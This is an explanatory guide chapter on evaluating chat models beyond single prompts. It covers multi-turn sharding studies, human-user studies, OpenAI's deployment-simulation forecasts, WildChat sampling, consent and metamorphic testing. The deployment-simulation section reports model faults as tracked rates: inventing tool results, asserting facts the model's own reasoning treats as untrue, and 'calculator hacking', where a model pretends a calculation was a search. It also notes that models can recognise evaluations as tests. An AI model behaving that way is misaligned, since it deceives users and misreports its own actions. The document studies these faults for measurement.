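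## How well do single-prompt scores predict conversations?

A test that gives each item as one complete message in a new chat measures only single replies, even if the scorer is fair and the test uses the released chat program. People often type part of a request, read the reply and then add the rest. Researchers give models the same task in one message and in parts over several messages to find out what single-message tests don't measure.

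### One task, in one message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into shards, short messages that together contain the same information. They used a language model to draft the splits, then checked and corrected them.

One of the instructions was a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. How long will he need to get 60? In slightly different words, its shards were:

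1. When will Jay be ready for the snowball fight?
2. He's fighting his sister.
3. He makes 20 an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

The models got each task in three forms:

- **Full:** the original instruction in one message.
- **Concatenated:** all the shards in one message, as a list.
- **Sharded:** at most one shard per message, with a reply from the model after each.

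The concatenated form, which lists all the shards in one prompt, is a control. If a model does well on the full instruction but badly on the list, the rewording caused the drop. If it does well on both but badly when the shards arrive one at a time, the conversation caused the drop.

In the sharded form, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It could see all the shards and the conversation so far, and it chose the next shard and reworded it to fit. It also decided whether each reply attempted an answer, and the software scored every attempt. The conversation ended when the tested model got the answer right or the shards ran out. The tested model could make several attempts and get credit for the best, while the other two forms allowed only one. The researchers read several hundred conversations and found mistakes by GPT-4o-mini in fewer than 5% of them.

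The study covered 15 models and six tasks, with ten runs per instruction and more than 200,000 conversations in all. Every model scored lower on every task in the sharded form than in the full form, with an average drop of 39% of the full-form score. The table shows percentage scores from May 2025 for two small models and one of the strongest models of the time. API calls are commands that one program sends to another.

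| Model and task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, API calls | 82.9 | 83.0 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 63.9 | 62.6 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, database queries | 64.1 | 47.7 | 25.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B, API calls | 56.1 | 49.8 | 13.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B, arithmetic | 80.0 | 80.1 | 46.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B, database queries | 54.8 | 40.5 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, API calls | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
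| Gemini 2.5 Pro, arithmetic | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |

On arithmetic, rewording made almost no difference to any of these models' scores, so nearly all of the loss came from spreading the problem over several messages. On database queries, rewording alone accounted for 16 of the 38 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost.

Single-prompt comparisons can be misleading. In the API results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Llama-3.1-8B by 15 points with full instructions in a single prompt, but trailed it by 9 points in conversation.

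### Rewording and model size

Rewording alone hurt small models more than most large ones. On average across tasks, Llama-3.1-8B kept 91.6% of its full score in the concatenated form and OLMo-2-13B kept 86.5%, while GPT-4.1 kept 97.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score did not drop. Laban and colleagues conclude that small models are less robust to harmless changes in wording.

There are exceptions, though. Phi-4, which has only 14 billion parameters, kept 99.0% of its original score, while the much larger Llama 4 Scout kept 91.0%. Losing the same number of points also lowers this percentage more for a weak model than for a strong one. That may be why Faghih and colleagues, who measured the loss in points, found about the same drop at every size of Qwen3.

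### How a conversation goes wrong

Laban and colleagues identify four likely causes of the losses. The models answered before they had all the information, relied too much on their own earlier answers, gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long replies full of assumptions.

The snowball problem shows how the first two could combine. After the fourth message, a model might divide 60 by 20 and answer three hours. When the fifth message mentions melting, the model might keep that answer and add the time needed to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in three hours. Making 24 more takes 1.2 hours, so its new answer would be 4.2 hours. This is too low because more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

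Repeating the information at the end of a conversation recovers only part of the lost score. Averaged over four tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% in the concatenated form and 59.1% in the sharded form. When a final message listed all the shards again, the score rose to 76.6%. The model then had everything in one message, as in the concatenated form, but still scored 14 points lower, so something in the earlier conversation was lowering the score.

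The loss also depends on whether later messages change the answer. In a translation task, each message added two more sentences to translate. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about equally well in all three forms, presumably because they could translate each pair separately.

### Best runs and worst runs

An average can fall because a model can no longer do a task or because it does the task less consistently. To separate these, Laban and colleagues took the scores S from the ten runs of each instruction, on a scale of 0 to 100, and defined

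aptitude: A = 90th percentile of S,

unreliability: U = (90th percentile of S) − (10th percentile of S).

Aptitude is roughly the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. When instructions were sharded instead of given in full, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The researchers conclude that models mostly become less reliable in conversation rather than less able.

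That conclusion fits the small models less well. In the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B's unreliability rose only from 49 to 56 points and OLMo-2-13B's from 47 to 48, because both were already inconsistent with a single message. GPT-4.1's rose from 14 to 47. OLMo-2-13B's aptitude fell from 67 to 50, so even its good runs got much worse.

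Aptitude and unreliability can also stay the same even when performance drops sharply. On four of the six tasks an answer is simply right or wrong, so each run scores 0 or 100. If a model went from eight successes in ten runs to two on every instruction, its average score would fall from 80 to 20, but its aptitude and unreliability would both stay at 100. A developer who repeats a conversation ten times should therefore record the number of successes.

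Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, doesn't make conversations reliable. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions fell from 17.8 points to 2.8, but in conversations it stayed at about 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Commercial services aren't perfectly repeatable at that setting, and one different token in an early reply can change everything after it. A small model running on the developer's own computer may give identical replies to identical messages, but real users will word their messages differently, so the replies will still vary.

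### Whether newer models have fixed this

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, from February 2026, Laban's team repeated the 2025 experiment on newer large models and found that the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test in September 2026 on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and the smaller Qwen3-14B. The drop in scores varied a lot between tasks and models, and the models that scored best on full instructions didn't necessarily lose the least in conversation.

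They also tested how much a model's own earlier replies contribute to the drop. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. This raised the average score by only 2.7 points out of 100. They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. Most individual replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of these conversations at least one improved the result. Some of these improvements may be luck, since each conversation had about six replies to try, but a single bad reply does seem able to make the final result worse.

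*TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark with 490 scenarios, tested nine recent large models. They gave helpful replies during the conversation but still often failed to reconcile all of the user's requirements in the final decision.

The best evidence on small models comes from *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), which tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in May 2026. On arithmetic, all five lost at least 31% when they received the problems in pieces over several turns. The researchers then trained the models in two stages to close the gap.

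1. They fine-tuned each model on sharded conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details, and answers only once it has everything.
2. They ran two copies of the model on the same problem. One saw all the shards in a single message and the other saw them over several turns, after its own earlier replies. Training pushed the second copy's token probabilities for the final answer towards those of the first.

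The first stage of training alone made the models put off answering too often. After both stages, their scores in conversation reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores, closing 75% to 100% of the gap. No stronger model supplied the final answers, so the small models already had most of the arithmetic ability they needed but weren't using it in conversation. The training problems were new, but the researchers had split them up in the same way as the test problems, so the models may not do as well with people who change their minds or never give the missing detail.

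### When every message stands on its own

Many conversations are easier than these. Someone might ask for a pasta recipe, then a wine to go with it, then how to remove a wine stain, and each question makes sense by itself.

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer the same instruction worse at the end of a conversation than on its own. It took instructions from AlpacaEval, a popular set of chat prompts, and added related but self-contained exchanges before them, for up to eight user messages in total. A strong model wrote the earlier replies, so every tested model saw the same history. GPT-4.1 then compared each model's final answer with the same model's answer to the instruction alone. If a model does equally well both ways, its answer in conversation should win about 50% of these comparisons.

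The table gives results from March 2026 for three families of open models. The first column of figures shows each model's score on AlpacaEval itself, which compares the model's answers with a fixed set of answers.

| Model | Single-prompt score | Wins against its own single-prompt answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2% | 38.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6% | 48.5% |
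| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7% | 36.5% |

In every family, the larger model had a much better single-prompt score, but its answers in conversation beat its own single-prompt answers less often. This suggests that scale improves both kinds of answer without closing the gap between them. The larger models aren't necessarily worse in conversation, because their single-prompt answers were harder to beat.

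Part of the gap could come from the judge. Language models often rate longer answers higher, and a model may give shorter answers when earlier messages have already covered the subject. Graf and colleagues corrected for length when they compared models with the fixed answers, but not when they compared a model with itself.

### Where scale helps and where it doesn't

In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of model sizes. They gave multiple-choice medical questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In the single-message version, the model received all the options at once. In the conversation, it first chose between the right answer and one wrong one. Each later message suggested another wrong answer and asked the model to keep its answer or switch.

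A model had to be right at every step to score, so small error rates could add up over the conversation.

On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical exams, average accuracy fell from 57.4% to 41.0%. The table gives results for nine of the 17 models.

| Model | All options at once | One suggestion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% |
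| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 38.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 56.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 58.2% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2% | 5.9% |

Larger Llama and Qwen 2.5 models scored higher in conversation than smaller ones, but they didn't reliably lose fewer points from their single-prompt scores. On a second set of questions, based on real clinical cases, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 29 points, while the 8-billion-parameter one lost 11.

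The smallest Qwen 2.5 model in the table improved in conversation, but this may not reflect any skill, because a model that guessed at the first choice and then kept its answer would score 50%. Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all scored about 6% on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets of questions. Tossing a coin at each choice would give similar scores, 6.25% over four choices and 12.5% over three. The researchers believe these models may have been switching regardless of the question, but a fault in how the software asked for or read their answers could produce the same scores.

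Scale had mixed effects when the model had to resist wrong suggestions without a right answer to defend. The researchers removed the right answer and checked whether models kept choosing "none of the above". On MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B did so to the end 52.6% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter version only 32.7%. (The paper also reports how far these rates fell from a single-message baseline, but its baseline column repeats the accuracy figures from the other experiment, so those drops are unsafe to use.)

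In a further test, the model rejected a wrong answer and then got a second suggestion. The larger Llama accepted 92% of right suggestions and 39% of wrong ones, compared with 50% and 18% for the smaller one. The larger model was better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but it also accepted more of the wrong ones.

### What changes when the users are people

All of these experiments used scripted or simulated users. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), real people used two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer 396 MMLU questions on maths, physics and moral judgements. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations. Participants could ask the models whatever they liked, and got a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer.

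The researchers compared the accuracy of participants using the models with the accuracy of the models alone, which they measured in two ways. When a model had to answer with just a letter, the two scores differed by an average of 21 percentage points. When the model could write freely and another model picked out its answer, the average difference was 10 points. Letting a model reply as it does in use therefore makes a test more predictive, but the scores still don't match closely.

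A model's single-prompt accuracy on a question predicted the accuracy of people using the model poorly. The correlation was about 0.45. It would have been about 0.9 if people had matched the model's own success rate on every question.

One reason is that people usually don't use a chatbot the way benchmarks test it. In only 34% of conversations did the person ask more or less the original question, get an answer and submit it. Many people left out information. Some conversations ended in a wrong answer even though Llama-3.1-8B, given the full question, had been right in all 50 attempts. In only 23% of those conversations did the model give the right answer at some point.

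The accuracy gap between the models also shrank when people used them. When the models answered alone in free text, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B. The gap was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among people who first tried the question themselves.

The weaker model benefits more from people's help because it makes more mistakes for them to fix. The arithmetic is the same as for a scorer that passes some bad replies. Suppose people turn 20% of each model's right answers into wrong ones and correct 40% of its wrong answers. The gap between the models is then multiplied by 1 − 0.2 − 0.4, or 0.4, so a 25-point gap shrinks to 10 points.

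Chang and colleagues studied questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but that a person using it answered correctly. In 43% of these conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the model gave the right answer, so the person's way of asking had helped. In the rest, the person reached the right answer without getting it from the model. Some of these people will have noticed an error in the model's reasoning, and some will have guessed correctly among the four options.

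In any test with human users, a good result may reflect what the users already knew, so the developer also needs to know how well they do without the model.

A randomised study provides stronger evidence for large models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The table compares the models with the people using them.

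| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group, and they were worse at naming conditions. The transcripts suggest two reasons. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, and they often missed it because people had described only some of their symptoms. People then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results well.

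### What a developer can infer from a single-prompt score

Single-prompt scores can predict how very different models rank in conversation. When Graf and colleagues compared ten models with the fixed set of answers, the order in conversation matched the order on single prompts except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. But those models ranged from 16% to 89% on single prompts, and no message depended on an earlier one.

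Developers of small models usually face a harder choice, between two versions of the same model. Single-prompt tests can miss nearly all of the difference in how well the two versions converse. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 extra conversations. Its single-prompt chat score barely moved, from 23.9% to 25.1%, while its score in conversation rose from 10.0% to 24.1%. Its scores also fell from 81.3% to 76.7% on an instruction-following test and from 66.7% to 61.4% on MMLU. A developer who used only single-prompt tests would probably have rejected the new version, even though it was much better at conversation.

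A low score is usually more informative than a high one. In the sharded experiments of 2025, no model did better in conversation than with the full instruction, even though it could make several attempts. If a model can't solve the snowball problem when the user gives it in one message, it probably won't solve it when the user spreads it over five, unless the user helps. But a high score doesn't show how likely a model is to fail when the problem is spread over several messages.

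None of these studies tested a model with fewer than a billion parameters, and none measured small talk. "Tell me a joke" can be answered without earlier messages, so a single-prompt test may cover it well enough. Replies to "But how are you?" and "You just told me that" depend on what came before.

A developer can check for this by rewriting some existing test questions in the full, concatenated and sharded forms. This takes little work, since Laban and colleagues prepared 100 instructions in about three hours with a language model's help. The questions should need information from several messages, so that the model can't pass by answering only the last one. The concatenated form is worth keeping for a small model because, without it, a failure caused by the new wording would look like a failure to handle conversation.

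## How can real conversations be turned into tests?

An old test question split across several messages is still a question the developer wrote. Users type things that no developer would think of, so their conversations are a better source of new test inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses real conversations to test new models before release, a method called deployment simulation. The evidence for it comes from very large models, but a small project can copy most of the steps.

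### Replaying old conversations with a new model

An opening is a conversation up to and including one of the user's messages. It may contain several earlier exchanges. The method has five steps.

1. **Sample openings.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, giving every eligible message the same chance. They keep everything before each message and delete everything after it.
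2. **Regenerate the next reply.** The new model answers each opening, in software that resembles the real service.
3. **Audit the replies.** An automated program searches them for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Estimate the rates.** The researchers write grading instructions for each fault, freeze them, and count how many replies have it.
5. **Check after release.** They apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

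If K of N replies have a fault, the forecast is K/N. This estimates the average, over the openings that the old model's users produced, of

P(the new model's reply has the fault | opening).

The rate after release is an average over the new model's own openings, so the forecast can be wrong if people use the new model differently or if the test software doesn't behave like the real service.

Step 1 samples messages, so a conversation with 20 user messages is 20 times as likely to contribute an opening as a conversation with one. This suits a developer who wants to estimate the share of replies that are bad. To estimate the share of conversations that go wrong, the developer should instead sample whole conversations and judge every reply in them.

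### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 faults, including hateful content and lying about search results. They revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release, but fixed them before looking at the outcomes. Their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

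OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. But a high correlation is easy to achieve because some faults are a hundred times as common as others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

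Predicting whether a fault will become more or less common is harder. The researchers compared the simulation with hard prompts, which OpenAI had picked because earlier models misbehaved on them. In the 13 cases where the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

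Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Every model passed all of those prompts, so they couldn't show which version was worse, even though the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of 2.5 to 18.

On average, the simulation scored slightly worse than the assumption that nothing would change, though it was closer for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 faults. The table shows five of these faults, as rates per 100,000 replies.

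| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The scoring rule gave the most weight to common faults. The simulation gained a lot by correctly predicting the rise in false claims about tools, but lost about as much on invented facts. It did best where rates had changed, coming closer than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. A forecast of no change is fairly accurate when rates change little, but developers can't use it to anticipate new problems.

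### Why the test software caused the largest errors

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation underestimated how often this happens by a factor of 21.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own users' openings through the test software. This let them split each error into two factors:

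forecast / actual rate = (rate on old openings / rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings / actual rate).

Both rates in the first factor come from GPT-5.4 running in the test software, so that factor measures the effect of changing the openings. In the second factor, the model and openings are the same as in real use, so any difference, apart from chance, comes from the software.

The software accounted for most of the largest errors. If the software had matched the real service, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they produced the replies through a different pipeline from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this.

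Tools make it harder for a test to match a real conversation because their results depend on files and websites that keep changing. In a separate experiment on coding, OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools and asked a second model to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, after the imitator received the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool use and read-only access to the network. OpenAI has kept using the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

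The developer of a small model can run the same check in an afternoon. Suppose nine of 60 replies in the released chat program were empty, but only one is empty when the harness replays the same 60 openings with the same model. The developer should fix the harness before trusting its other results.

### Representative prompts and hand-picked ones

A test can mislead even if each prompt in it is realistic, because the mix of prompts affects the score. For example, a developer's hand-picked test might contain equal numbers of easy and hard prompts when 90% of users' messages are easy and 10% are hard.

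| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies to easy messages | 5% | 10% |
| Bad replies to hard messages | 60% | 40% |
| Bad replies in the hand-picked test | 32.5% | 25% |
| Bad replies that users see | 10.5% | 13% |

The new version looks better in the test but is worse for users. A representative sample avoids this because it contains easy and hard messages in about the same proportions as real conversations.

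Williams and colleagues also tried to convert hard-prompt scores into real rates, using the relationship between the two in earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, this method predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the simulation predicted 12.0, while the actual rate was 11.4.

Real prompts are also harder to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but it recognised nearly all of the traditional tests, often because of their exam-style wording. This advantage matters less for a model with 60 million parameters, which is unlikely to detect that it is being tested.

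Hand-picked prompts are still better for finding rare, serious faults. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a small project's sample will miss faults that are far more common. A developer who worries about how a model replies to messages on self-harm should write test messages on that subject and report the results separately.

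### Public conversations as a substitute

A project without its own users can use public conversations instead. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They come from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and explicitly agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, June 2026) tested whether public conversations could replace private ones. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then used the rates of 19 faults in those replies to forecast the rates in real use. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11.

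In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Testing with WildChat correctly identified which of two models had more of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it's a weak basis for choosing between two similar versions.

The results were much worse for faults that involve tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six faults in this group, and the errors for these six were about 37 times as large as those for the other faults. The same post gives an average error of only 3.6-fold for a set of faults that includes all six, so the two figures must average the errors differently. A few extreme misses could explain the larger figure. WildChat contains few conversations that involve tools or long tasks, and about 67% of the sample had no more than two user messages.

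These error figures apply to large models and faults such as hateful content. Nobody has tested how well WildChat predicts how often a small model gives empty or looping replies.

### Drawing and filtering a public sample

The developer should filter the raw WildChat file before drawing a random sample, because it contains many near-copies and many requests that a small chat model isn't meant to handle.

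1. **Remove copies.** In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), researchers removed near-duplicates from the 478,498 English conversations, which left 384,336. Some come from automated programs that send the same template over and over. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers grouped prompts by their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. This rule needs an exception for short messages, because otherwise only five people could say "hi".
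2. **Exclude what the model isn't for.** The developer should write the rule down before seeing any of the model's replies, and record how much it removes. "No programming and no requests for images" is a fair rule for a small-talk model. "No confusing messages" isn't, because users will send them.
3. **Keep the short messages.** The researchers in *Would this change your answer?* dropped very short prompts because the replies gave them little to explain. A chat model has to answer these messages. About 3% of Sheahan and Carroll's sample consisted of a single greeting.
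4. **Separate people as well as messages.** One person's messages resemble each other. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, all of a user's conversations went into the same set, so nobody appeared in both training and testing. The hashed IP addresses that *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes in WildChat offer a rough way to do this, although several people can share an address.
5. **Search for overlap with the training data.** WildChat is popular as fine-tuning data, so its messages may not be untried inputs. A developer who starts from someone else's open model often can't find out, and should treat a good score with more suspicion.
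6. **Draw at random and seal the result.** Anything the developer reads while choosing filters should stay out of the sealed set.

A random sample of 300 conversations would contain only about nine that consist of a lone greeting. A developer who cares about greetings can draw 50 more and score them separately. Adding them to the main score would give greetings too much weight, unless the developer weights each group by its real share:

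overall rate = Σ (share of group k) × (rate of bad replies in group k).

A developer can also test a model on every user message in a conversation. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), researchers took 100 WildChat users, held out each user's last five conversations, and had the model being tested answer every user message in them. Another model then compared each answer with ChatGPT's original one. A small model would lose nearly every one of these comparisons, so it is more useful to judge whether each of its replies is acceptable.

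### Asking a few strangers for messages

People who tried GPT-4 for free in 2023 may not resemble the people who will use a small chat program. Testers can instead ask some of the intended users for messages, and a very small study shows that this is practical. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained chat models with 8.8 to 29.5 million parameters to write the first few words of a reply, which a large model then finishes. To test the combination, they collected 200 prompts from eight people using a chatbot.

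Requests for advice or explanations made up 93.5% of those prompts. This may reflect what the eight people expected of a chatbot, so a small-talk model needs testers who know that it's for small talk. The developer should tell them the purpose and nothing else, for example:

"This is a small program for everyday conversation. Please chat with it for ten minutes, as you would if you had found it yourself."

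The instructions shouldn't include sample messages, because people will imitate them and the test will again contain the developer's wording. The instructions also shouldn't list the model's skills, because someone who reads that the model can give definitions is likely to ask for one.

The testers should be people who haven't followed the project. Friends who have heard about it for months know what the model can do and may avoid asking for anything else. The developer shouldn't sit beside the testers or explain odd replies, since ordinary users won't have that help.

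The software should save each message exactly as typed, because correcting the punctuation would have hidden the "Hello" fault in Stv120's model. It should also save the whole conversation, the settings and a code for each person. The codes let a developer count how many people the messages came from, which matters because a developer learns less from eight people who send 25 messages each than from 200 people who send one each.

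The developer can split the conversations by person, using some people's for development and putting other people's in the sealed set. After using a development message to fix the model, the developer can add it to the tier tests.

Steps 3 to 5 of OpenAI's method also work at this scale. The developer reads the replies to the development messages, lists the faults, and freezes the list and the grading instructions. After running the sealed set, the developer writes down a forecast, such as "about 15% of replies will ignore the question", and compares it with what happens when new people use the program. A forecast can fail even if the model hasn't changed. In Williams and colleagues' data, fault rates typically varied more over the weeks of a single model's use than between one model and the next. Comparisons between versions should therefore use the same messages.

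### Consent and privacy

Participants should agree to have their conversations used in a test set, not just to try the chatbot. Before the first message, they should know what the program saves, who will read it, how long the developer will keep it, whether anyone will publish it and how to have it deleted. If a commercial language model will grade the replies, they should also know that their messages will go to the company that runs the model.

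Cheng and colleagues told participants the purpose of the user study and removed or obscured details that might identify people. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let the company use their chats to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats and business accounts, removed identifying information automatically, and published only overall rates.

A developer can reduce the risk further by asking people not to type real names or health details. Some people will type them anyway, so someone has to check the messages. The checker can replace real details with invented ones, changing "my sister Joanna in Leeds" to "my sister Karen in Hull", which keeps the sentence natural. Placeholders, as in "my sister [NAME] in [PLACE]", give the model text that no user would send. A story may still be recognisable after the names are changed, and then the safest course is to delete it.

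These precautions change the sample. People who agree to share their chats may talk about different things from those who refuse, and the deleted messages are often personal. The developer should record how many messages they removed and why, since the results don't cover them.

### Letting the small model write its own side

OpenAI's method may suit small models badly because the earlier replies in a WildChat opening came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A small model would be continuing a conversation that a much better model has kept on track. This is like teacher forcing, but with whole replies instead of tokens. If the small model would have started looping in its first reply, the test would never show how the conversation would have gone after that.

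The remedy is to have the small model generate every earlier reply itself. This is an inference from how small models fail, and no study described here has tested it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their models rarely lose track of a conversation. Li and colleagues' experiment with "Acknowledged" also suggests that a model's earlier replies have only a small effect on average, though the models they tested were much larger than most hobby models. Cheng and colleagues' work supports the remedy, because their tiny models were more likely to have gone wrong the more they had written. A large model had to correct 3.7% of their openings after four words, 8.4% after eight and 16.4% after 16.

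The developer can measure how the small model's earlier replies affect its last one by running each conversation twice. In the first run, the chat starts empty, and the software sends the user's messages one at a time and keeps the small model's replies. In the second, the stronger model's replies stay in place and the small model writes only the last one. If, say, 35 of 50 last replies are good in the second run but only 18 in the first, the small model's earlier replies are probably making its last one worse.

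Recorded user messages are hard to reuse in a test because the user wrote them in response to another model's replies. Suppose the user asks for a name for a dog, ChatGPT suggests Biscuit and Marmalade, and the user writes, "Ha, the second one. What about a middle name?" If the small model suggested only Rex, there is no second name to refer to, so a bad reply to that message is weak evidence of a bad model.

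The developer can keep only follow-ups that would make sense after any reasonable reply, such as "Something shorter, please", and should choose them before running the model. This removes many of the messages that refer to earlier replies, which are often the hardest for a small model. To test those properly, a person or a program playing the user has to read what the model wrote and respond to it.

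## Can programs and simulated users supply untried inputs?

Collecting real messages takes time, and the user in a recorded conversation can't respond to what a new model writes. Software can produce test messages much faster by altering existing ones, searching for ones that make the model fail, or playing the user.

### Changing a message in known ways

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software with three types of test.

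- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple examples with known answers.
- An **invariance test** changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as swapping two letters.
- A **directional test** changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction.

Researchers used the testing tool CheckList on five programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed 3.8% to 10.4% of the verdicts. On negated sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three commercial programs were wrong at least 90% of the time. A program built on the language model BERT was wrong on 84.8% of them, although it scored 92.7% on a standard test. In a user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

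Invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing, which software engineers have used since 1998 on programs whose correct output is hard to determine. A metamorphic relation has the form

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where f is the program. If two inputs are related in one way, their outputs should be related in another. The table applies this to an invented seed message, "Anna lent Tom her umbrella. Who has it now?" The right answer is Tom.

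| Change | Variant | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "Anna letn Tom her umbrella. Who has it now?" | Same as for the seed |
| Case | "anna lent tom her umbrella. who has it now?" | Same as for the seed |
| Sentence order | "Who has Anna's umbrella now? She lent it to Tom." | Same as for the seed |
| Name | "Anna lent Omar her umbrella. Who has it now?" | Omar instead of Tom |
| Word order | "Tom lent Anna his umbrella. Who has it now?" | Anna instead of Tom |
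| Negation | "Anna didn't lend Tom her umbrella. Who has it now?" | No longer Tom |

The first three rows only check that the answer stays the same, so a model that gives an empty reply every time would pass them. The developer should check the reply to the seed first. Small talk needs looser relations, because two good replies to a greeting may share no words. For example, requiring a greeting in reply to both "Hello." and "Hello" would have caught the punctuation fault in Stv120's model.

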